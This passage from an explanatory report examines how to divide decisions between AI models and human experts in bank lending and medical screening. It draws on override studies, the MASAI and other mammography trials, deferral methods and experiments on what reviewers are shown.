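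Chen and colleagues estimate that these loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, and would have earned 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. But officers' changes reduced the profit on 43% of loans, so they looked at when officers did better or worse. The table converts their results into percentage points of the amount lent. Most of these effects are large compared with the officers' average contribution, which was only 0.2 points.

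| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support for the borrower | +0.5 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.4 |
| Notes are unusually long | +0.4 |
| Notes discuss the business's prospects | +0.2 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.0 |
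| Officer is behind on the day's approvals | −0.7 |
| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | −0.6 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | −1.5 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | −0.5 |
| Decision falls around a public holiday | −0.4 |
| Decision falls in the busiest hours of the day | −0.2 |

The first five rows measure soft information. Chen and colleagues attribute the next three to officers' incentives and personal ties, and the last two to fatigue. They treat outside loans and requests for documents as signs of algorithm aversion, which is the least convincing of these labels. A borrower with several lenders is a harder case, and Jansen and colleagues' underwriters did badly on hard cases even when no algorithm was involved. One officer did tell Chen and colleagues that, after ten years in the job, officers had better judgment than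 the model.

On 1 July 2024 the company began evaluating officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. Until then, the number of approvals had been an important target and there was no formal rule on loan quality. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects added significantly more profit than before, and shared origins and remote offices no longer made a significant difference. But falling behind colleagues, fatigue and the two supposed signs of algorithm aversion did more harm than before. Officers who would answer for defaults apparently put more work into their decisions but also trusted their own judgment more, even where the AI's was better.

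This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the company separated its loan approval department from its sales operation around the same time. Either the new policy or the separation could explain the results. The comparison examined when officers' changes were profitable but did not test whether the new policy raised profits overall.

### How the profit estimate depends on what the borrower would have done

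The 12,109 yuan had to be calculated, because nobody observed what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objected most strongly to its assumption that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the larger repayments bankrupt the borrower, the calculation assigns the same default to the AI's smaller loan, so the comparison understates the harm from the officer's worst kind of mistake.

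Chen and colleagues make another, equally important assumption, that a borrower with half the credit limit would borrow half as much. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. They assume that under the AI's limit the borrower would have drawn only 50,000, earning the company 3,491, so they credit the officer with the extra 2,442.

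But the AI's limit would have covered the full 100,000 yuan. If the borrower needed that much and would have paid the higher rate, the AI's terms would have earned twice 3,491, or 6,982 yuan, and the officer cost the company about 1,050 yuan. The officer's contribution to the same loan can therefore be a gain or a loss, depending on what we assume about the borrower.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with larger limits do borrow more, although officers presumably give larger limits to people who want more money. When they instead assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount wherever the AI's limit allowed it, all three effects for incentives and personal ties remained significant, but only two of the five for soft information and one of the four for aversion and fatigue did. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that personal ties and targets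 make officers' changes worse, but weaker evidence that officers, on average, earn the company more than the AI would have.

### The applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Any test based on past loans also has what researchers call the selective-labels problem. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so nobody knows how rejected applicants would have repaid.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical-looking files. After interviews, officers refuse 40 and lend to 60, of whom six default. The bank's records show a 10% default rate for this kind of file, and a model trained on them will predict 10%. If the officers are good judges, perhaps 16 of the 40 they refused would have defaulted. If the bank then relied on the model and approved all 100 without interviews, 22 would default, more than twice the predicted rate, because the prediction held only for applicants who had passed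 an interview. If the officers are merely prejudiced, the refused applicants would also have defaulted at 10%, and the interviews are worthless. The bank can't tell from its records which is true, because they are the same in both cases.

Most lending data cannot show which rejected applicants would have repaid, as Costello and colleagues note. This also distorts the record of overrides, because the bank finds out who was right when an officer approves someone the model would refuse, but not when an officer refuses someone the model would approve. Privacy law even prevents the lender in Zhejiang from keeping information on rejected applications. Chen and colleagues say that officers there rarely refuse applicants whom the AI recommends. Liu asked for a count, suggesting that the missing outcomes would matter little if these refusals were under 5% of applications and considerably more at 20%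 or 30%. Medicine has a similar problem, since a hospital may never learn the diagnosis of a patient it sent home without a scan.

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants just beyond the cutoff. The invented bank from earlier in the report would lose an average of $1,200 on each applicant with a 24% chance of default, so 50 such loans would cost it about $60,000. A bank that assigns applications to officers at random can instead compare strict officers with lenient ones, which is cheaper. If a strict officer approves 60% of applicants and a lenient one approves 80%, the lenient officer's extra loans give some idea of whether the applicants the strict officer narrowly refused would have repaid. The comparison provides no information about applicants whom every officer refuses.

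### A short test protocol

A bank or hospital could run the test as follows.

1. **Start with old cases.** Choose several hundred to a few thousand cases with known outcomes that played no part in training the model, in roughly the mix that staff see at work. If staff with the model depart from it in a quarter of cases, detecting a three-point difference in accuracy takes about 2,200 cases, and more if only a few people assess them.

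2. **Get all three results.** Run the model alone. Randomly assign each case to staff who decide without the model or to staff who use it, with the screen and the time limits they would have at work.

3. **Score what the institution cares about.** Weight misses and false alarms, or wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by their costs. Record time as well, since software that saves two minutes without adding errors may be worth having.

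4. **Compare the pair with the better of the two alone.** Then repeat the comparison for groups of cases chosen in advance, such as companies with little public data. A person who adds nothing on average may still add a lot in one group.

5. **Find out what the person knew.** Ask staff to write down their reason for each override before anyone knows the outcome. Check whether their decisions predict outcomes once the model's score is taken into account, and which kinds of reason go with good overrides. Knowing more does not guarantee a better decision. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the clinical history reduced radiologists' errors only slightly.

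6. **Estimate the missing outcomes.** Count the cases without an outcome, by what the model and the person each recommended. Work out the result twice, assuming first that all the refused applicants would have repaid and then that they would have defaulted at the highest plausible rate. If the two answers disagree about whether the person helps, the bank needs random approvals or a comparison of strict and lenient officers.

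7. **Confirm the result on live cases.** Old files leave out the interview and the bedside, so they tend to understate what people add. Randomly send new cases to the model alone or to a person using it, where the law and patient safety allow. Measure profit or harm per application or patient received, including those refused or sent home. A process that lent only to the ten safest applicants would have an excellent default rate and almost no income.

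## Deciding which cases go to the model, the person or both

If testing shows which kinds of cases people judge better than the model does, an institution can send those to people and let the model decide the rest. Suppose a hospital tests its staff and its model on 1,000 old cases. The model gives confident scores to 600 and uncertain scores to the other 400.

| Cases | Model alone | Person who sees the model's score |
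|---|---|---|
| 600 confident | 98% right (588) | 93% right (558) |
| 400 uncertain | 65% right (260) | 78% right (312) |
| All 1,000 | 848 right | 870 right |

The hospital gets more cases right by splitting them between the model and staff than by giving them all to either one. The model gets 588 right among the cases it is confident about, and staff get 312 right among the uncertain ones, for a total of 900. Staff also review 60% fewer cases than under full review. If the hospital had to treat every case the same way, it would choose full staff review, which gets 870 right, over full automation, which gets 848.

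On cases where the model is confident, staff get 30 fewer right than the model does because they reject its correct advice more often than they fix its mistakes. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did the same with the 85%-accurate tool.

The total of 900 assumes that staff stay as accurate on the hard cases when they no longer see the easy ones. They might improve with more time for each case, or get worse if seeing only hard cases tires them. Even if they get worse, the split beats full review as long as they get more than 70.5% of the uncertain cases right.

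### Finding the boundary

Real scores don't fall into two clear groups, so someone has to set the confidence level above which the model decides alone. Agarwal and colleagues give a four-step method in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*.

1. Calibrate the model's score, x, using past cases with known answers.
2. Show people the score. Give them cases from across the whole range, let them decide, and record how often they are right at each score. This share is called V(x).
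3. Work out how often the model would be right alone. If it always picks the likelier answer, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Scores of 90% and 10% both give 90%.
4. Compare the two figures. Let the model decide wherever max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and send every other case to a person.

The accuracy of the whole arrangement is the average, over all cases, of whichever figure is larger:

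max{ V(x), x, 1 − x }

V(x) already reflects what people know, how they weigh the score and how hard they try, so the designer doesn't have to measure each separately. It also shows when automation can improve accuracy. If people combined the score with their own information perfectly, they would never do worse than the score alone, so V(x) would never fall below max(x, 1 − x). Automation would then save time but not make decisions more accurate.

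The method relies on the assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording on the screen or on which other cases the model decides. Without this assumption, a hospital would have to repeat the second step for every arrangement it was considering.

### A test with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw a calibrated score from GPT-4o, which had no web access. The participants were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

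These averages are almost identical, but the results at particular scores differ. When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When its score was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

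Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of five policies. They then tested all five in September 2024 on new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
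| People decide everything with the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with one of three coarse scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without a score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. An error that large on the most important policies would make the method of little use, because the best policy beat letting GPT-4o decide everything by the same 1.6 points. For the two policies with automation, however, the predictions were off by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The largest error was for people working without a score, probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also slightly easier for people.

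The first two rows show that most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the model and people. With the model deciding the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its score on the rest added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, it was right on 86.4% of them. Its true accuracy is probably higher, because the researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. The best split would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over full automation. The researchers predicted these effects from how people responded to scores in 2024 and did not run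 a new experiment.

### From fact-checking to clinics and banks

A hospital can use the same method but would need its own cutoffs, because the 33% and 69% came from amateurs who trusted their own judgment too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. The 227 radiologists in the earlier experiment weighed their own readings about correctly but heavily discounted the AI. Either error can make V(x) low, and the only way to know how low it will be for a given group of professionals is to measure it.

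The assumption behind the method may also fail in clinics. The participants' unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). A radiologist and a model reading the same X-ray probably agree much more, and the assumption usually fails when the two share information. This failure would matter more for predicting the effect of hiding or simplifying the score than for deciding what to automate, because the hospital measures V(x) with the score on the screen.

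The method also needs correct answers for all kinds of cases. Fact-checkers have a database of these, but a bank doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a hospital often has only other doctors' opinions. Finally, the version that Agarwal and colleagues tested treats both kinds of error as equally bad. They point out that a designer can replace accuracy with another measurable goal, and a lender would have to.

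### Approve, refer or decline

Take the invented bank again, which earns $6,000 on a repaid loan and loses $24,000 on a default. If p is the probability of default, approving an applicant is worth, on average:

6,000 × (1 − p) − 24,000 × p

This is zero at the bank's 20% cutoff, which is therefore its break-even default rate.

Now suppose the bank can refer an application to an officer. Each review costs $300 in staff time. Officers approve 90% of the applicants who would repay and 40% of those who would default. A referral is then worth:

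0.9 × 6,000 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 24,000 × p − 300

The bank should choose whichever of the three actions is worth the most.

| Probability of default | Approve | Refer | Decline | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5,100 | $4,650 | $0 | Approve |
| 15% | $1,500 | $2,850 | $0 | Refer |
| 24% | −$1,200 | $1,500 | $0 | Refer |
| 40% | −$6,000 | −$900 | $0 | Decline |

The exact boundaries are 6% and 34%. Below 6%, so few applicants default that the officer's mistaken refusals and the cost of the review outweigh the defaults avoided. Above 34%, the loans officers approve no longer earn enough to cover the cost of the reviews. The bakery, at 24%, is in the middle band, so under this rule the bank would not have recommended declining it before an officer reviewed it.

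The width of the middle band depends on how accurately the officers judge applicants. If they approved 85% of the applicants who would repay and 70% of those who would default, only applications with a predicted default risk between about 15% and 22% would be worth referring. If they could not tell the two groups apart, no applications would be worth referring.

A lender should therefore set the band based on its officers' results rather than just refer whatever looks borderline. In Jansen and colleagues' experiment with a car lender, underwriters underperformed the machine most on the riskier and more complex loans. A lender whose underwriters performed similarly would lose money by sending them its hardest applications. Lenders should also measure officers' results separately in each range of scores, because officers probably won't approve the same share of good applicants at 10% as at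 30%.

### Learning to defer

A score summarizes everything the model has about a case in one number, and two cases with the same score can differ in how much a person would add. In 2020 the computer scientists Mozannar and Sontag published a method, called learning to defer, that uses the full details of each case. Its rule, when all errors are equally bad, is to send case z to the person if:

Pr(person is right | z) > Pr(model is right | z)

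Here z is all the data the software has on the case. The software learns from past cases, each with the person's decision and the correct answer, to classify cases and choose which ones to hand over. Suppose a bank's officers are good at judging restaurants and bad at judging builders. If a restaurant and a builder both score 24%, a rule based only on V(x) treats them alike, but learning to defer could refer the restaurant to an officer and let the model decide on the builder.

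Agarwal and colleagues object that this kind of method treats people's accuracy as fixed, although people change their beliefs and effort in response to what the software shows them and which cases it sends. When the researchers used the accuracy of participants who saw no score to predict results under the coarse three-score policy, they got 61% for the lowest scores and 74% for the highest. The observed figures were 73% and 78%, and the predictions from V(x) were 73% and 79%. A bank could reduce this problem by training the software on decisions that officers made with the score in front of them. But the bank would need many more past decisions than it needs to estimate V(x), because the software has to learn how officers do on each kind of application.

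Either approach takes a lot of data, and a theorem shows why a designer can't do without it. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn two calibrated predictions, such as a doctor's and a model's, into a decision. Unless a rule essentially always follows the same predictor, it will in some circumstances do worse than the less accurate of the two. One party can safely take over cases where it is certain, but being very confident is not enough. The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing more about how the two predictions are related, and results from real cases supply that information.

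### Dividing the task instead of the cases

The RSNA report outlines three workflows from Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal for separate roles in radiology. In the AI-first workflow, software starts the job, for example by gathering relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first workflow, the radiologist begins the diagnosis and software helps with later tasks, such as writing the report and recommending follow-up. In case allocation, software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

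V(x) is directly useful only for case allocation. The other two workflows divide the work on a single case, which could avoid having to combine two opinions. For example, a radiologist who receives a summary of the patient's history has no second reading of the scan to weigh against their own. But if the summary leaves out the patient's weight loss, it may mislead them as badly as a wrong score would.

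An "AI first" workflow doesn't necessarily separate the roles. If the software in the RSNA report's trauma centre passes its overnight findings to a radiologist who then reads the same X-rays, the radiologist is again weighing a second opinion on the same image, which the 227 radiologists did badly. The shared cases in the allocation workflow have the same problem.

Rajpurkar and Topol describe their framework as a starting point and call for pilot programmes in real clinics. Rajpurkar told the RSNA that the breakthrough comes when practices stop asking "Which model?" and start asking which to use when. Large trials have already tested case allocation in breast screening.

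### Breast screening with fewer readings

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which a software score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each level. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

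Radiologists could see the score. For examinations scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after reading the image without the marks. Radiologists were instructed to recall any woman in the riskiest 1% for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

The software therefore never cleared a woman by itself. Sending nine-tenths of examinations to one radiologist instead of two should cut readings by about 45%, and the actual reduction was 44.2%. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the later count of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening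 result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than double reading, with almost the same rate of false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026, reports the final results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

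The result for interval cancers is less certain than some reports suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says AI reduced the rate of later diagnoses by 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

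Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the other 65. Some might never have harmed the woman, and Lång and colleagues list detecting such cancers, called overdiagnosis, as a possible side effect. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue, though about half of these were high-grade. The trial is strong evidence that the procedure saves radiologists' time without missing more cancers, and weaker evidence that it spares women serious illness.

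MASAI is also only a partial test of separate roles. In the AI group, software allocated the scans and radiologists also saw its scores and marks, so the trial can't show how much the allocation and the display each contributed. Taib and colleagues found that readers miss more cancers when the software has missed them, which is some reason to worry about the single reader, who can see that the score is low. If this happened in MASAI, the extra cancers found elsewhere outnumbered the additional misses. A third group with the same allocation but no scores or marks on the screen would have separated the two effects.

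### Letting software clear scans alone

MASAI could save readings because Sweden had two radiologists reading each scan. A programme with one reader per scan can save a comparable share of readings only if it leaves some scans without a human reader.

In a Spanish study published in March 2026, scans that AI software classified as low risk counted as normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists, with AI support, read the rest. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the study covered 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 and used the same version of the software as MASAI. Compared with ordinary double reading, this approach cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%.

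For every 1,000 women, the procedure found about one more cancer and recalled about seven more women, six of whom did not have cancer. That may be worthwhile, but it means the procedure changed screening results as well as saving labour. Detection improved only with ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, workload fell by 65.5% but detection and recall stayed about the same.

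The detection rate doesn't include cancers that appear later in women whom the software cleared. These women bear the risk of removing the radiologist, so a programme should follow them for years before treating the procedure as safe.

Old scans give a rough idea of how many cancers software might miss. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only the scans that software rated as high risk, they would have done about 70% fewer readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that would be about 16 missed cancers per 100,000 women screened. The estimate leaves out any extra cancers that radiologists would have found with the software's help on the scans they still read.

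England's EDITH trial, the largest now under way, is more cautious. It began in November 2026 and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports for Xinhua that at least one radiologist will still read every scan. If the trial succeeds, some scans may need only one radiologist instead of two. Like MASAI, EDITH will not show whether software can safely clear scans alone.

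### Why keep a person on every decision

The calculations so far favour automating the cases where the model does better. But they depend on past averages, and a confident score can be badly wrong about a case that differs from past ones in a way the data don't show. Suppose a town's largest employer announces that it will close, and hundreds of its workers with spotless credit records apply for loans. The bank's model still gives them a 2% risk of default and approves them automatically. A loan officer who lives in the town would know that the risk is higher.

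This is a good reason to let officers suspend automatic approval for a group of applicants, but a weaker reason to have them review every application. In the example of 1,000 cases, having a person review the 600 high-confidence cases caused 30 extra errors. Unusual cases would have to be common or very costly to make up for that, and officers would have to spot them among hundreds of routine ones.

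Conditions can also change for all cases at once. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography software in the UK's National Health Service. On 115,973 old mammograms, the software caught 54.1% of cancers, including those diagnosed up to 39 months later, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 43.7%. But when the researchers ran the software on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new data differed so much from the old. A hospital that used the old threshold to automate decisions would have sent the wrong cases to the software.

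Results can vary just as much from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, puts the average AUROC of such software at about 0.89, but estimates that the figure in a new setting could be from 0.73 to 0.96. It concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader, after local testing, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. The Spanish study has since added some evidence for replacement, though only from one region of Spain.

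Having a person review every case would not necessarily catch such a change, since people tend to check less when a model is usually right. The NHS researchers found theirs by running the software silently before relying on it. After launch, a hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the automated cases without seeing the score, and move the boundary if the results change. This would take far less time than reviewing every case, but it has to be in place from the start, because once nobody reads the automated cases, the hospital gets no new data on how well people would do on them.

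Appeals can replace some human review in lending. Refused applicants know about the refusal and have reason to contest it, so a bank can let the model decline applications and have an officer review those whose applicants object. The officer needs the power to reverse the decision and access to facts that the model did not have. Appeals would do little for cancer screening, because a woman whom software has wrongly cleared doesn't know that anything is wrong until she has symptoms. The case for human review is therefore stronger for scans that software would clear than for loans that a model would decline.

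Some people will object to an automated refusal or all-clear, however accurate it is. They may want someone to have considered their case and to be answerable for the result. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may prefer people to make final decisions, and the law sometimes requires a person to be involved. Accuracy figures can't settle whether that preference is right, but they can show how much accuracy would be lost by following it. On the 5,000 statements that Agarwal and colleagues used to compare models, if people decided every case with GPT-4o's score, accuracy would be an estimated 1.6 points lower than with the best split. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated loss is 3.7 points, because people would have more correct answers to overrule.

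## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and when

After an institution decides which cases people will review, it has to design the screen they use. The screen can show the model's answer immediately or hide it until the reviewer has given their own. It can show an exact score or only a recommendation, with or without reasons, and it can make the reviewer stop and think before accepting the advice.

Several of these choices mainly change how often people follow the model. If the model is more accurate than they are, following it more often will raise their average accuracy, even though they also copy more of its mistakes. A higher average can therefore hide a rise in over-deference, so the most useful trials report results separately for right and wrong advice.

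### Who answers first

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking the reviewer to answer before seeing the model's prediction should reduce this. But someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up when the model is right.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven physicians could see the chatbot's analysis from the start, while the other 43 answered first and could then revise.

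The physicians who answered first averaged 75% before they saw the chatbot's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it from the start averaged 85%. The three-point gap was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the analysis from the start scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

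That result favours showing the AI's answer first, but the trial was a poor test of over-deference. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the chatbot alone scored 87%, so agreeing with it usually helped. Some advice still did harm, because among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the chatbot's analysis, though they rose in 52.

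Asking physicians first also affected the chatbot, even though it was instructed to disregard their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% when the chatbot had. A second opinion that echoes the first adds little and may give the physician false confidence. A hospital can avoid this by having the software save its own answer before it receives the physician's.

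*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements in four studies of medical diagnosis. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

| Study | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor sees AI's answer first | Doctor answers first | Second doctor settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (14 doctors) | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Heart tracings (44 participants) | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
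| Spine X-rays (16 doctors) | 79% | 78% | – | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy videos (256 participants) | 77% | 82% | – | 80% | 85% |

In both studies that compared the two orders, people did better when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. On the heart tracings, people who answered first ended up less accurate than the AI alone, probably because they kept too many of their own wrong answers. Part of the 16-point gap between the orders may also come from differences between the groups, since nobody measured how well the AI-first group read the tracings unaided.

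In the last column, the doctor never sees the AI's answer. If the doctor and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor reads the case without seeing either answer, and the majority wins. Cabitza and colleagues simulated this arrangement using the unaided answers they had already collected. If each doctor is right with probability H, the AI is right with probability A, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

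H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree and the second doctor sides with whichever is right. For the knee scans, H is 0.76 and A is 0.80, so the formula gives 87%, the same as the simulation. For the endoscopy videos, the formula predicted 89% but the simulation gave 85%. Some videos were probably hard for everyone, so the errors were not independent.

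The formula also shows when a second doctor is worth having. The majority overrules the AI only when both doctors disagree with it. On a yes-or-no question, two independent doctors who are each right 76% of the time are right in 91% of the cases where they agree, so they should overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time. But if each is right only 54% of the time, as on the heart tracings, they are right in just 58% of the cases where they agree and should not overrule an AI that is right 70% of the time.

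At the agreement rates in these four studies, the arrangement would need 26 to 39 extra readings per 100 cases. It avoids anchoring because no doctor sees the AI's answer, but this also means a doctor can't use that answer to look again at something they missed.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a large study, gives the clearest reason to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and primary care doctors did worse if they had seen its answer first. But the order made little difference in Pesapane and colleagues' mammography experiment.

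Showing the AI's answer first is therefore likely to help when the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer. Asking the reviewer first gives some protection against the AI's mistakes, but only if the reviewer is reasonably accurate without the AI. In the dermatology study, the people who deferred most to the AI were also the least accurate without it (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT News).

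### An exact score or a simple recommendation

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether lenders would make better decisions with less detail. They recruited 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or refuse 50 past applications to the lender Home Credit. The specialists saw facts such as the applicant's income, time in their current job and credit scores, and earned ten cents for each correct decision.

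For some applications, the specialists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the applicant would repay on time. For others, they saw only whether that estimate was above or below a cutoff, which the researchers call a coarsened signal. Each specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions.

| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
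| Application and exact score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

With the 50% cutoff, the specialists were four percentage points more accurate than with the exact score and took about three seconds (7%) less per application. They were still much less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 82% of the time. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time.

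An exact score contains all the information in a yes-or-no signal, so a perfect reasoner could never do better with the signal alone. The specialists did better with the signal because they gave the AI too little weight. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and a loan officer knows nothing useful that the AI doesn't. The officer should approve everyone with a score above 50%. Instead, the officer gives the AI's evidence half weight and treats their own reading of the file as separate evidence. The table shows what happens to four applicants who should all be approved. Its last column assumes that scores above 50% average 75%.

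| Officer's own estimate | AI's score | Final estimate after seeing the score | Final estimate after seeing "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 42%, refuse | 54%, approve |
| 40% | 95% | 74%, approve | 54%, approve |
| 30% | 55% | 32%, refuse | 43%, refuse |
| 30% | 95% | 65%, approve | 43%, refuse |

Hiding the exact score groups the weak 55% with much stronger scores, so the officer changes their mind about the first applicant. But it also makes the 95% look weaker, so the officer refuses the last applicant. Whether the simple signal helps overall depends on how many applicants are in each position. In the experiment, it helped mainly by reducing wrong rejections, especially when the specialist's own estimate was between 34% and 66%.

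The cutoff has to be in the right place, since cutoffs of 30% and 70% brought no benefit. Dreyfuss and Hoong work out where to put it by considering when officers will follow the signal. An officer will approve an application that looks very strong and refuse one that looks very weak whatever the signal, so the signal changes decisions only on the applications in between.

A small change in the cutoff alters the recommendation for applicants whose scores are close to it. It also alters how persuasive officers find "above" and "below", and so how often they follow them. If this second effect is small, and the applications on which officers follow the signal are otherwise typical, the best cutoff is roughly the one the bank would use if the AI decided alone. That is 50% in the experiment, where both kinds of error count equally, and a 20% default risk for the invented bank, which already uses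 that cutoff.

The main limitation is that the specialists had no contextual information. A loan officer who has interviewed the applicant may need the exact score to judge how much the interview should change the decision. With a cutoff of 20%, the bakery's 24% default risk and another applicant's 60% risk would both appear as "decline". A new contract to supply a school might justify overriding the first recommendation but not the second, and an officer who saw only "decline" could not tell them apart.

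That may be why Agarwal and colleagues found no gain from coarse scores in their fact-checking experiment, where participants could search the web for evidence that the AI lacked. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including their participants (amateurs rather than professionals) and the number of levels (three rather than two). Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, gives a theoretical reason for caution. He shows that redesigning information does least to correct a biased reasoner in the decisions where information is most valuable to a perfect one.

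When Dreyfuss and Hoong let loan specialists choose what to see, 69 chose the exact score, 45 chose a yes-or-no signal and 35 chose no AI.

### How reliable the model is on this case

A screen can also show how far to trust the model. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes stating a system's overall accuracy as the most common approach. It reports that, in an experiment with 272 people, showing overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing accuracy on similar past cases did. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment.

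The participants were members of the public, not clinicians. They used facts such as age, education and type of work to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40, and participants learned the correct answer after each decision.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
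| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

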